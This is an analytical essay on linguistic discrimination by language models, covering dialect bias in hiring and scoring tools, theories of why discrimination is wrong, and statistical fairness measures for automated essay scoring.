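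*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes an argument by Helm and colleagues (2024) that the design of language technology builds in preferences for certain languages. Such systems are precise in the languages of dominant groups but much less able to express concepts that matter to other communities. Swahili, for instance, has different words for raw and cooked rice. English has one word for both, so a program that translates everything through English could turn a sentence about a guest enjoying cooked rice into one about raw rice. More Swahili text would not fix this as long as every translation still passed through English.

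*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* goes further and calls the gap between how widely people use a language and how little of it exists online a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. That seems too quick, because a community can understand its own experiences without a single web page in its language. The injustice arises when its members depend on software to make themselves understood, for example at a government office that relies on machine translation.

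Mollema adopts the four forms described by Kay and colleagues and adds a fifth, "generative hermeneutical erasure". He fears that people who rely on models trained mostly on Western text will gradually lose their own concepts. His example is the Akan people of Ghana, whose concepts include *sunsum*, roughly what activates a person, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT questions such as "What drives a person?", and no answer mentioned any of four Akan concepts.

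This is weak evidence of erasure. The questions, as Mollema prints them, are in English and don't mention Ghana, so an answer about *sunsum* would have been surprising. He grants that models can define these words and says they needn't use them by default. A better test would be to ask the questions in an Akan language, then follow regular users to see whether they use the concepts less over time. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, model suggestions made descriptions of Diwali in essays more generic. That offers some support for the first step, but it doesn't show that anyone forgot what the festival means.

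The three accounts can also lead to different recommendations. Suppose a developer greatly improves a chatbot's Twi, an Akan language, but its answers still explain fatherhood in Western terms. Akan speakers would have better access to information, which would reduce the injustice that Kay and colleagues describe. But if more people used the chatbot as a result, the erasure that Mollema describes could speed up. Helm and colleagues would object that the developer had added a language without making room for the ideas its speakers express in it.

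Models could also reduce hermeneutical injustice. Many people lack a concept that others already have, and someone who describes her boss's behaviour to a chatbot may learn that it has a name and is illegal. Kay and colleagues suggest using generative models to help people develop new ways of expressing their experiences. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, doubts that models can detect missing concepts, because they learn from what people have already put into words.

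### Can a system without beliefs give someone too little credit?

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* attributes testimonial injustice to models themselves when they give lower scores to sentences that mention a group or follow its linguistic norms. This stretches the concept too far. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was disbelieved, since it may have nothing to do with whether the sentence is true.

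*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) quotes Fricker as saying that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice if and only if the hearer's prejudice about the speaker's identity causes the lack of credibility. A model can reproduce a stereotype, but it is at least doubtful that it holds a prejudice as a person does.

Medicine provides a clearer case. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi studies software that predicts whether patients will misuse opioid painkillers. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) describes a patient called Kathryn who was in acute pain and had never misused drugs. The software gave her a high risk score, so she was denied medication and had little chance to convince anyone that the score was wrong.

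Here the score leads people to disbelieve someone. Kay and colleagues hold that algorithmic testimonial injustice works this way in general, with people giving the algorithm more credibility than it deserves. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* helps explain why that can wrong a third person. It argues that credibility can be a finite good, so giving too much of it can be unjust, as can giving too little. When a detector flags a student's work as AI-written and the student denies using AI, a teacher can't fully believe both.

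But the teacher may simply trust the software and have no prejudice against second-language users. The student then suffers no testimonial injustice by Fricker's strict definition, although her teacher disbelieves her just as unfairly. It seems better to widen the definition than to exclude such cases. Mollema describes a structural version, proposed by the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer, in which the injustice comes from how institutions organise testimony. A university rule that a detector's result outweighs a student's denial would qualify, as would a benefits office's policy of letting software reject claimants' statements before an official reads them.

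Mollema also calls AI systems "quasi-knowers", which can process information for a purpose but have no intentions or real understanding. That may be enough for a system's output to serve as a verdict on someone's credibility, but not to make the system blameworthy. Crawford, in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, argues that testimonial injustice is wrong because it involves a failure of justifiability between people. On that view, a university can wrong a student by choosing to trust a detector over her, but the detector itself can't wrong her because it can't owe her a justification.

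So a system can produce the lack of credit, but the people who build it or rely on it are responsible for the wrong. A university can therefore avoid much of the injustice, even without a better detector, by looking at a student's drafts and taking her explanation seriously.

### Harms that single decisions don't show

#### Switching to the standard

Many AAE speakers code-switch every day, moving between language varieties to suit the situation, and software can require them to do it more. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which African American users had difficulty controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke. Chatbots create a similar incentive, since Pan and colleagues found that forms such as *y'all* made models less accurate. A user who notices this may start rewriting her questions in SAE.

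Rewriting a message in the standard form of a language takes only a little time and attention, but the effort adds up, and the user may also conclude that her own way of writing isn't welcome. Someone who hasn't mastered the standard form can't switch at all. A company that compares the quality of its chatbot's answers across users won't detect the problem from its ordinary records, because they contain only the messages users sent, not the wording they started with. But people already adjust their writing to their readers, and most would use the standard form in a letter to an employer whether a person or software read it, so only the extra switching that software causes should count against it.

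#### Holding back

People who expect to be misjudged may say nothing. Kay and colleagues discuss what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls "testimonial smothering", in which speakers are so used to being ignored or misunderstood that they keep what they know to themselves. Similarly, someone who has heard that software screens out people who write like her may not apply for a job.

An unfair process can look fair when people who expect rejection don't apply. Suppose 100 qualified AAE speakers and 100 qualified SAE speakers want a job, but 40 of the AAE speakers don't apply for this reason. If the software accepts half the applicants from each group, an auditor will find equal acceptance rates, even though 50 SAE speakers and only 30 AAE speakers were accepted. It remains unclear how many people don't apply because of language models. To find out, researchers would have to survey people who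 never applied.

#### The same rejection everywhere

A single employer's odd preferences do limited damage, because an applicant can try elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask what changes when many employers use the same software. They note that over a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used HireVue to screen applicants.

Their argument starts from the claim that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone. They call a decision procedure arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good workers, but she has no duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. She may still wrong applicants if she announced different criteria and they relied on them, and an arbitrary decision can wrong people in settings that require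 accuracy, such as criminal justice. Rejecting someone because of race is also wrong, but not because it is arbitrary.

Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when it produces "systemic and unjustified exclusion from important opportunities". How much the exclusion matters depends on the number and importance of the opportunities a person loses. Systemic exclusion needs a justification, and an arbitrary procedure has none. A procedure that serves the employers' aims has some justification, but that may not be enough if it shuts a person out of most jobs.

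The arithmetic shows why averages miss this. Suppose that each of *n* employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability *e*. Then:

chance that all reject the applicant, if their errors are independent = eⁿ

chance that all reject the applicant, if they share one model that always gives the same answer = e

If ten employers each have an error rate of 20 percent and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten make the same errors, the chance is 1 in 5. The average number of wrongful rejections per applicant is two in both cases. The pymetrics records fall somewhere between these extremes, with more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce.

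Using different suppliers may not be enough, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another identifies all except Alice. Each is right about 999 people, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If the software picks one of the two models at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice will get some interviews, without any loss of accuracy.

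This would help people with unusual individual traits, such as the candidate in the French exam who typed *è* in place of *e*. It would do much less for AAE speakers. All 19 models that Törnberg tested were less likely to call AAE writers hireable, so choosing among them at random would still leave those writers at a disadvantage. Creel and Hellman recognise that a tool may exclude a disadvantaged group and not just scattered individuals, and they treat this as a moral problem whether or not the tool is arbitrary. (Whether it is also wrongful discrimination depends on what makes discrimination wrong.)

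### Would human judges do less harm?

All of these harms are older than language models. Landlords in Woodside offered an AAE caller far fewer appointments than an SAE caller, and doctors can disbelieve patients in pain without using a risk score. Automated judgement is sometimes better than human judgement. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues studied lacked employers' preference for white names, and the best French scoring system outperformed single human raters.

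Some of the groups that models misjudge also benefit from them. Second-language users gain from translation and writing help, though it may also add to the pressure to write in a standard form. A Bengali speaker who gets a worse answer than an English speaker can object to the inequality, but she may still be better off than with no answer. By contrast, an applicant whom a hiring model marks down for writing in African American English gets nothing from the model in return, and she may have done better with a human reader.

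To find out whether she would have done better, researchers would need to give the same applications, in both varieties, to the model and to the people it would replace. Paid online workers would be a poor substitute for experienced recruiters or examiners. The researchers would also need a measure of quality that is independent of both the model's and the people's judgments, such as later performance at work.

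The comparison should include these measurements as well:

- How often do the same people lose everywhere? If ten human employers each wrongly rejected 40 percent of qualified AAE writers independently, only about 1 in 10,000 would fail with all ten. A shared model that wrongly rejected the same 20 percent every time would make half as many errors but shut out 1 in 5. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since employers in one town may share a prejudice, so researchers would have to measure the overlap for both.
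- What happens when people and models decide together? Creel and Hellman cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky to show that software which only advises can lead to more unequal outcomes than people or software deciding alone.
- How many more judgements does the software make possible? A landlord with time to read 20 applications may use a model to rank 500, or to check applicants' social media posts, which he would never have read himself.
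- Can people get a mistake corrected? Researchers could compare how often a rejected applicant or accused student persuades a human judge to reconsider, with and without a score on the screen.
- Who changes how they write, or stays away, when they know that a model will read their text? Researchers could tell some potential applicants that software will screen them and others that a person will, then compare who applies and how they write.

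## When is it wrong to judge someone by their language?

Judging someone by their language is easiest to justify when the job depends on language, as an editor's does, and hardest when language is irrelevant to the job. Many decisions fall in between, because people treat writing as a sign of something else, such as clear speech or reliability. Most philosophers agree that discrimination is often wrong but disagree about why. Their disagreement matters more when a language model makes the judgement, because some explanations depend on attitudes that a model may not have.

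### One application, three jobs

Suppose a woman applies for three jobs and writes this in each application:

> I been working nights since 2021 and I don't never miss a shift. My supervisor be asking me to train the new people.

Another applicant has the same record and describes it in SAE:

> I have been working nights since 2021 and I never miss a shift. My supervisor often asks me to train the new people.

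A model ranks the application written in African American English lower for all three jobs: editing a newspaper that publishes in Standard American English, answering emergency calls, and moving goods in a warehouse.

The newspaper has a good reason to care about SAE, because an editor has to notice where a text departs from it. But many AAE speakers also write SAE, so the woman's application in AAE doesn't show whether she can edit in SAE. A short editing test would show this. At a publisher of novels with dialogue in AAE, her knowledge of AAE would count in her favour.

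An emergency call handler must understand callers and be easy for them to understand, which is why Peters uses this job to illustrate a reasonable rejection. But written grammar is a poor proxy for clear speech, since *don't never* doesn't indicate how someone sounds on the phone. Knowing AAE could even help, because a handler who took the habitual *be* in "my mother be passing out" for a mistake might not realise that she passes out repeatedly. A simulated call would test directly whether the applicant and callers can understand each other.

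For the warehouse job, the variety an applicant writes in is neither part of the work nor a reliable sign of anything the work requires. The employer should care about attendance and experience, which are identical in the two applications. Workers may have to read safety notices in SAE, but writing in AAE is not evidence that someone can't read them.

Most jobs are more like the warehouse job than the editor's. Chiesa and Galeotti (2018), in *Linguistic Justice and Analytic Philosophy*, make a similar point about second-language users. They consider unequal access to other jobs a much wider concern for justice, because jobs that plainly require command of a language, such as interpreting, are a small part of the market.

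Whether a trait is relevant to a firm's aims doesn't alone determine whether an employer who relies on it is discriminating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant owner who won't hire people of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. The owner is discriminating even though race is relevant to profit in this case. An employer who picks staff by tossing a coin isn't discriminating, although the result of the toss is irrelevant to the firm's aims.

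### When customers prefer the standard

Customers sometimes prefer standard speech. Chiesa and Galeotti cite a study in which people were more likely to buy a product advertised in standard American English than in English with a Mandarin Chinese or French accent. *The complexities of linguistic discrimination* (Drożdżowicz and Peled, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public heard a defence lawyer's closing speech in several English accents. The most prestigious accent scored highly for intelligence and professionalism, and a West Midlands accent scored poorly. Most respondents said they would feel uncomfortable having a lawyer with a regional accent represent them.

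Suppose the warehouse worker also texts customers about late deliveries. If customers misread her texts and miss their parcels, the firm has a reason to give her standard messages to send. If they understand the texts but think less of the firm, the only problem is their attitude. Rejecting her to please them is acting on their prejudice, even if the firm doesn't share it.

Choosing a lawyer by accent is a harder case. A defendant may have no prejudice about accents but fear that the jury does, and it is hard to blame someone facing prison for acting on that fear. A law firm that stopped recruiting people with regional accents would be doing something worse, because it would turn a prejudice it expects from jurors into a rule about who can become a lawyer. Jurors would then have fewer chances to get used to such accents. In the experiment, respondents whose own accent resembled the speaker's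 were somewhat more favourable to regional accents.

Customer preference doesn't excuse the model in the three original cases. Newspaper readers see the edited article and not the editor's job application, emergency callers don't choose who answers, and few customers hear from the person who packed their order.

### Language as the target and as the trigger

Drożdżowicz and Peled distinguish two forms of linguistic discrimination. The first is treating people unfairly because of their language itself, for example by denying a minority the right to use its language in public institutions. In the second, a linguistic feature triggers prejudice about something else, such as race, class or place of origin. A single act can involve both. They mention that speakers of African American English face discrimination both because of their race and because they use that variety.

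Two warehouse managers might reject the AAE application for different reasons. One thinks AAE is broken English and would also reject a white applicant who wrote it. The other has no opinion about grammar but guesses that the applicant is Black and expects her to be lazy. Learning that AAE has rules might change the first manager's mind but probably not the second's. Removing names from applications wouldn't stop either of them, because both are reacting to the writing.

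Models seem to show both patterns. Claude Haiku inferred from AAE that the writer was Black, while other models marked down German dialects, where race is unlikely to be the reason.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it doesn't neatly separate prejudice about language from prejudice about people. SAE gained its reputation for correctness partly from the status of the people who used it, so the manager who dislikes "broken English" may have inherited a judgement about the people who speak it. Even if he objects only to the grammar, his objection will mostly exclude Black applicants.

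### Direct and indirect discrimination

On a common definition, someone discriminates against a person by disadvantaging her because of a trait she has. This leaves open whether the act is wrong. Discrimination is direct when the decision-maker represents the person as having the trait, perhaps unconsciously, and this helps to explain the disadvantage. It is indirect when the decision doesn't depend on such a representation but still has worse effects on people with the trait than on others. (Courts use the same terms with their own tests.)

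The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates indirect discrimination with an employer who fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, a rule under which far more women than men lose their jobs. Direct discrimination can be unintentional, since the employer may have an unconscious bias, and indirect discrimination can be intentional, since an employer might choose the height rule to get rid of women. A real need can justify a rule with unequal effects, as it might if firefighters had to be tall to work safely.

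A warehouse that rejects every application with three departures from SAE directly disadvantages people for how they write and indirectly disadvantages Black applicants. With a language model, it is harder to tell whether the racial discrimination is direct or indirect. If the model represents the writer as Black and this lowers her score, the discrimination is direct. An employer who sees only the score can't tell whether this happened. Yang could detect a text's dialect almost perfectly from the numbers inside a model, but this doesn't show that the model also inferred the writer's race or used it.

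A natural test is whether the applicant would have done better if she had been white. The philosopher Lily Hu has shown, in an argument about sexual harassment, that the answer to such questions depends on what else we keep the same. If a white applicant sent the identical AAE text and the model rejected her too, race would seem to make no difference. But if the applicant had been white, she would probably have grown up with a different variety of English and written a different application, which the model might have accepted. Keeping the text the same is the better test for direct racial discrimination because it isolates the effect of race, while letting the text change is better for indirect discrimination, which works through differences such as dialect.

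Some philosophers doubt that indirect discrimination is really discrimination. Eidelson argues that including it makes the concept too broad, since a government that failed to increase school funding would then discriminate against every disadvantaged group that the decision hit hardest. He still thinks there can be good reasons to prohibit indirect discrimination, because a ban can open up opportunities for disadvantaged groups. The warehouse applicant could therefore have a strong case for changing the software even if Eidelson is right that indirect discrimination is not really discrimination.

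### What makes discrimination wrong?

Philosophers developed the main answers with human decision-makers in mind. Those answers give different results when a model with no opinion of the warehouse applicant ranks her too low for an interview.

#### Harm and disrespect

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that this harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off. He also counts the cumulative effect of many small acts. *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (Arneson, 2006) discusses people with a mild racial preference about where to live. Each person's choice may look permissible, yet together the choices can do great social harm. This is a problem for the harm account, because no individual's choice makes much difference. The problem is smaller for a developer whose model marks down AAE for thousands of employers,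 since one decision about that model can affect a large part of the total harm.

The harm account has more trouble with discrimination that leaves someone no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who fires a woman because of her sex but hides his motive. She finds a better job and never learns the truth. Many people would say he still wronged her. Defenders of the harm account can reply that he showed a bad character without acting wrongly, or that people should follow a general rule against discrimination because it usually does harm. The first reply does not apply to software, because software has no character.

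Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues instead that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for someone's personhood, which includes her equality with others and her autonomy. Respecting her as an equal means giving her interests the same weight as anyone else's. The man who fired the woman didn't do this, however well things turned out for her. Someone can also show disrespect without hatred, simply by failing to care.

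A model doesn't weigh anyone's interests, so on this account people must be the ones who commit the wrong. An employer who discovers that the software marks down AAE, and keeps it because switching would be a nuisance, treats the applicants' interests as less important than his own convenience, but one who tested the software carefully and missed the problem has not shown disrespect. Some philosophers object to this approach because they think motives affect how much blame a person deserves, not whether the act was permissible. For example, they would say that someone who saves a drowning child for a reward still does the right thing. But T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of that general view, makes an exception for discrimination.

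#### Demeaning treatment

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, starts from the fact that everyone constantly distinguishes between people. One law makes Black passengers sit at the back of the bus, and another refuses driving licences to people under 16. Both sort people by a trait they didn't choose, but only the first demeans them. In her sense, to demean people is to express that they have less worth than others while having the power to put them down. She holds that an act's meaning depends on its history and social setting, whatever the person doing it intends.

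This makes her account easier to apply to a model. If an employer's screening report calls an AAE writer lazy, the description is demeaning in a society with a long-standing stereotype of Black people as lazy, even though no person wrote it. A bare score is a harder case. Ranking people by dialect could express contempt for speakers of the lower-ranked dialect, but it is hard to say what a score expresses if nobody can tell that dialect affected it.

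Eidelson doubts that social meaning can make an act wrong by itself. If a tourist uses a slur without knowing what it means, and he wasn't careless and nobody is harmed, it is hard to find anything wrong with what he did. A model is a little like that tourist, but an employer who knows the stereotype and circulates the report is not.

#### Subordination and denied freedom

Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, argues that discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as equals, which can happen in several ways. One is to keep a social group in a lower position. She describes four common features of such subordination:

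- The group has less power and authority in many areas of life, including less authority to have its complaints believed.
- Its members have, or others think they have, traits that attract less respect or more condemnation.
- Stereotypes about those traits make the inequality seem justified.
- Policies and physical structures suit a dominant group so well that its needs look normal and other people's look exceptional. A step at a shop door, for example, suits people who walk and keeps out people in wheelchairs.

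Moreau calls the last of these "structural accommodations." An application process that assumes everyone writes SAE is probably an example. It suits people who grew up with SAE, and they are unlikely to notice this.

She thinks Hellman puts too much weight on messages. A restaurant that makes its waitresses wear tight clothes and high heels sends a message about women, but it also restricts their movement and gives them less control over how they present themselves than the waiters have. Those effects would matter even if the dress code sent no message. The same is true of an unexplained low score that keeps AAE speakers out of work.

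Discrimination can also deny people what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without treating a trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a disadvantage, and without having it constantly on one's mind. Her chapter in the same book, *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, discusses two men whom a Colorado baker refused a wedding cake because they were marrying each other. Another bakery gave them a free cake with a rainbow on it, but they still felt wronged. Moreau attributes this to the refusal having made their sexuality an issue in planning their wedding. Similarly, the warehouse applicant who expects a model to judge her grammar has to think about what it will infer from *don't never* before she can mention her attendance record.

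Moreau adds a third wrong, denying people access to basic goods, which are whatever they need to be, and be seen as, full and equal members of their society. A job is a basic good for many people. Critics reply that all three wrongs may be forms of subordination, since people are constantly aware of a trait they have mostly when their group has low status.

#### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the accounts to four versions of the warehouse case.

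| What happens | Harm | Disrespect | Demeaning treatment | Subordination or denied freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer knows that the model marks down AAE and keeps using it. The applicant stays unemployed. | Wrong | Wrong | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| The employer tested the model carefully but missed the bias. The applicant stays unemployed. | Wrong | Not wrong | Unclear | Wrong |
| The employer knows about the bias. The applicant soon finds a better job and never learns why he rejected her. | Not wrong, if only overall harm counts | Wrong | Probably wrong | Probably wrong |
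| The model's report calls the applicant lazy. The employer deletes it and hires her. | Not wrong | Not wrong | Possibly wrong | Probably not wrong |

The careful employer is the most important case for language models, because tests often miss bias. It seems unfair to condemn him, but also unfair to tell the applicant she has no complaint. Moreau distinguishes culpability from responsibility for costs. By that distinction, the employer may owe the applicant a new assessment, and have to pay for it, without deserving blame for the first one. This fits the case better than the view that nothing wrong happened because nobody showed disrespect.

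### What if dialect predicts performance?

Suppose the warehouse checks its records and finds that 30 percent of the people who applied in AAE left within six months, compared with 25 percent of those who applied in SAE. (The figures are invented.) The managers have nothing against AAE, but they want staff who stay, and ignoring the difference would mean discarding information. States generalise in a similar way when they refuse driving licences to everyone under 16, including some who would drive safely.

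The gain would be small compared with the harm to applicants. If the firm hired 100 SAE writers in place of 100 AAE writers, 75 of them would stay instead of 70. To gain those five, it would turn away 70 people who would have stayed. The firm could probably make better predictions from applicants' attendance records, and also knowing their dialect might not improve those predictions.

The firm should also ask why the difference exists. If more AAE speakers leave because supervisors mock the way they talk, the firm would be using the results of its own bad treatment as a reason to reject people. Moreau points out that even accurate generalisations can help keep a group in a lower position. Hellman thinks indirect discrimination can compound an earlier injustice. If bad schools gave some applicants less practice in SAE, for example, an employer who rejects them for it adds to the damage the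 schools did.

#### Treating people as individuals

Taken literally, the common complaint that the firm fails to treat the applicant as an individual would rule out almost any prediction. Even a good attendance record predicts future attendance only because people with good records tend to keep them up.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, interprets the duty to treat people as individuals as a requirement to respect their autonomy, not a ban on generalising. His later article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* explains that this means taking due account of what someone's "self-defining choices" reveal about her. Lippert-Rasmussen argues instead that treating someone as an individual means using the right kind and amount of evidence about her. On both views, the warehouse may use statistics but may not ignore that this applicant has turned up for every shift since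 2021. On Eidelson's view, her use of AAE may itself be a choice about how to present herself. Taking that choice seriously would mean trying to understand it, not treating it as a sign of laziness.

#### Do moral stakes raise the evidence needed?

The philosopher Rima Basu describes in *The Specter of Normative Conflict* how unfair it seems to believe something about a person merely because of statistics. Some philosophers conclude that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone. Their usual example is a waiter who has accurate figures showing that Black diners tip less than average. They argue that these figures alone don't justify believing that the Black diner at his table will tip badly. Opponents answer that only evidence can determine what someone ought to believe. They think the waiter may misjudge what an average shows about one person, or may treat the diner badly,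 but that how much a mistake would wrong the diner can't change what the figures support.

The dispute matters less for a model that returns a probability. A 30 percent chance of leaving doesn't support the belief that the applicant will leave, whatever the moral stakes. The firm still has to decide what to do with the number, and both sides can agree that it should look for better evidence before rejecting the applicant.

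High stakes can also favour caution in hiring. If an emergency call handler misunderstands callers, someone may die, so the service has good reason to reject applicants it doubts. But the same risk is a reason to use the most accurate test available. A service that screened out AAE writers to be safe and skipped the simulated call could hire someone who writes perfect SAE but panics on the phone.

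### Can't applicants just write SAE?

Unlike race, the way a person writes can change with practice. Many AAE speakers already write SAE, and SAE speakers also adjust their language, since few of them write to an employer the way they text a friend. An applicant who knows the convention and ignores it could therefore seem responsible for the result, like someone who wears beachwear to an interview.

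However, being able to choose a trait doesn't make it fair to penalise people for it. People can change their religion or marital status, but penalising them for either can still be discrimination. Moreau accepts that nobody has a right to avoid every burden a trait brings. Among other things, she asks whether a burden comes from people's own choices or from other people's assumptions about them. A Muslim woman who can't raise the money for a pilgrimage has no complaint against the people who didn't donate. She does have one if her employer needlessly makes her work at prayer times, which forces her to choose between her religion and her job. Likewise, anyone who wants to play professional hockey in Canada must accept years of training and fierce competition, but a woman shouldn't have to accept a ban on women.

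Learning SAE to become an editor is like training for hockey, because the work requires it. The requirement is still harder to meet for people who have to study SAE than for those who grew up with it. For the warehouse job, writing in AAE is a disadvantage only because of what readers assume about people who write that way. Switching to SAE is also harder for some people than for others. A second-language user may study for decades and still leave traces of her first language in everything she writes.

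The comparison with beachwear has some force if the advertisement asked for applications in SAE, because ignoring an instruction may indicate how a person will behave at work. But the employer would need a reason for the instruction beyond testing whether applicants follow it, since a warehouse could also test that by asking for applications in Latin.

### Doesn't everyone benefit from a shared standard?

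Chiesa and Galeotti describe the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's explanation of how English spread around the world. People tend to learn the language they are most likely to be able to use, and a mixed group tends to speak the language most of its members know, even if some speak another better. Each tendency strengthens the other, so a common language can spread without anyone imposing it. Everyone might prefer the common language to be their own, but they would rather share someone else's than be unable to communicate. On this argument, expecting SAE from applicants helps maintain a common language that is useful to all of them. A warehouse with workers from a dozen countries can't print its safety notices in every variety of English, and if employers stopped caring about SAE, fewer people might learn it.

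Van Parijs points out that everyone benefits from a common language, but only those who didn't grow up speaking it have to make the effort to learn it. He considers this unfair, and one remedy would be to tax native speakers to fund other people's lessons. A libertarian would answer that this is not unjust, since nobody forced anyone or violated their rights.

Chiesa and Galeotti take a position between these two, arguing that a disadvantage becomes an injustice when it threatens people's basic rights or their fair chance at opportunities. Academic philosophers who work in a second language are usually secure enough that their disadvantage doesn't qualify, though bias that discourages students from entering the field may. By this standard, the warehouse applicant has a stronger complaint than an established philosopher, because she may have few other ways to earn a living.

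The argument is also weaker for varieties of one language than for separate languages. Speakers of AAE and SAE can mostly understand each other already, and schools and broadcasters did much to establish the standard.

On Moreau's view, a shared standard can be harmless. She compares it to shops opening only during the day, which inconveniences people who work at night. If those people were mostly doctors and lawyers, the inconvenience wouldn't lower their standing. It is more troubling when many of them are cleaners and guards from immigrant groups that others already distrust. Similarly, a standard for safety notices does little harm by itself, but it becomes part of an injustice when people take departures from it as signs of laziness or stupidity.

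A shared standard is useful because people can understand it, and they can do that without using it in everything they write. The warehouse can print its notices in SAE, check that every new worker can follow them, and still hire the woman who wrote that she "don't never miss a shift."

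## What would a fair automated evaluation of people's writing require?

A fair evaluation measures the ability it is supposed to measure and gives equally able people the same score, whatever language variety they write in. Statisticians have several ways to check this, but some of the checks conflict, and most rely on human marks that may also be biased. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is fair in every use, but a school or employer can test a model for one use and decide in advance which results would rule it out.

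### What should the score measure?

Test designers call the quality they want to measure the construct. In a history essay, the construct may be how well students argue from evidence, while in a business English exam it is how well they write SAE. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) call a test fair when only differences in the construct cause differences in scores.

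A test can give one group an advantage without being unfair. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, give the example of an English test that is easier for people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet. They accept this advantage because it is relevant to understanding English. An advantage from a better computer screen, which can affect scores on some tests, is unfair because it has nothing to do with English.

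A phrase like *my supervisor be asking me* should lose marks in an exam on Standard American English (SAE) but not in an essay that tests historical argument. Whoever runs the evaluation has to decide whether it tests SAE before scoring anything. If they ask a model to rate something as vague as "professionalism", whether dialect affects the score will in effect depend on the model, and all 19 models that Törnberg tested were less likely to call African American English professional.

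Naming a construct doesn't justify it, since an employer could declare that every job requires perfect SAE. Testing specialists therefore ask whether a score is valid, meaning whether evidence supports a particular interpretation of it for a particular purpose. A grammar score might be valid for choosing editors but not warehouse workers. ETS, which runs the TOEFL, describes fairness as the extent to which conclusions and actions based on scores are valid for diverse groups of test takers.

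A system can agree with human markers and still measure the wrong thing. Madnani and colleagues point out that better writers tend to write longer essays, so length predicts human marks, but an essay shouldn't get a higher mark just for being longer. Standard spelling could cause the same problem. If students with more practice in SAE have usually also had more practice in writing arguments, a model may learn to lower the mark for argument when a student writes *workin*.

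### Comparing people of equal ability

To check a single test question, statisticians compare people from different groups who are equally able. Suppose a maths question describes a cricket match. Among pupils with the same total score, 70 percent of those who know cricket answer correctly, but only 50 percent of those who don't. Statisticians call this differential item functioning. A question is free of it when, at every level of ability:

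P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

A test question works the same way for every group if, once we know a pupil's ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answer. According to Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, a difference between groups of equal ability is necessary for a question to be biased, but not sufficient. For example, speakers of some languages find *a* and *the* especially hard, but a test of English can reasonably include them. Someone still has to judge whether the cause of a difference is relevant to what the test is meant to measure.

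Madnani and colleagues adapt this method to essays by comparing a feature that the scoring system measures, such as grammar, across groups of writers who got the same mark. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related method to language models used as raters. The method can show whether a model rates some groups more harshly, or rates more harshly under some conditions, such as when the questions in the prompt are in reverse order.

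These methods all depend on knowing who is equally able, which statisticians often judge by total score. If every question puts AAE speakers at the same disadvantage, their total scores will also be too low, and the comparison will not detect the bias.

### Three measures for essay scores

Let H be the human score for an essay and S the system's score. Loukina and colleagues use three measures, which Wilkens and colleagues also used for the French exam:

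- Overall score accuracy shows whether the system is equally accurate for every group. It is the share of the variation in (S − H)² that group membership explains.
- Overall score difference shows whether the system, compared with human raters, scores some groups too high or too low. It is the share of the variation in S − H that group membership explains.
- Conditional score difference shows whether the system treats groups differently when their human scores are the same. It is the additional share of the variation in S − H that group membership explains after accounting for H.

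Zero is the best result on all three. If a system scored half of one group one point too high and the other half one point too low, but scored everyone else correctly, it would do badly on overall score accuracy and perfectly on overall score difference.

Loukina and colleagues tried the measures on 26,710 spoken answers in English from speakers of six first languages. Human raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers built one artificial scorer that ignored the answers and used only people's home country and the country where they took the test. It gave people roughly the average score for where they came from, so it came close to perfect on overall score difference, with first language explaining 0.2 percent of the variation in its errors. After accounting for the human scores, however, first language explained a further 20.7 percent.

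A scorer with no information about first languages can also look biased. Another artificial scorer added random noise to the human scores, which lowered German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16. This happened because many of them had earned the top score, and an imprecise scorer tends to pull high scores down and low scores up. A more accurate scorer would fix the problem, so developers would waste their time looking for something unusual in how it handles German speakers.

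The researchers then compared three real scoring models. The table shows how much of the variation in scoring errors first language explained, in percent.

| Scoring model | Correlation with human scores | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.71 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| A separate model for each first language | 0.72 | not significant | 13.5 |
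| One model, without the features most affected by first language | 0.67 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Using a separate model for each first language removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional one, because the same answer could now get a different score depending on the speaker's first language. Loukina and colleagues consider a large conditional difference unacceptable in a high-stakes international exam. Dropping 43 of the 77 features halved it and slightly reduced accuracy. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) notes that fairness and accuracy often conflict.

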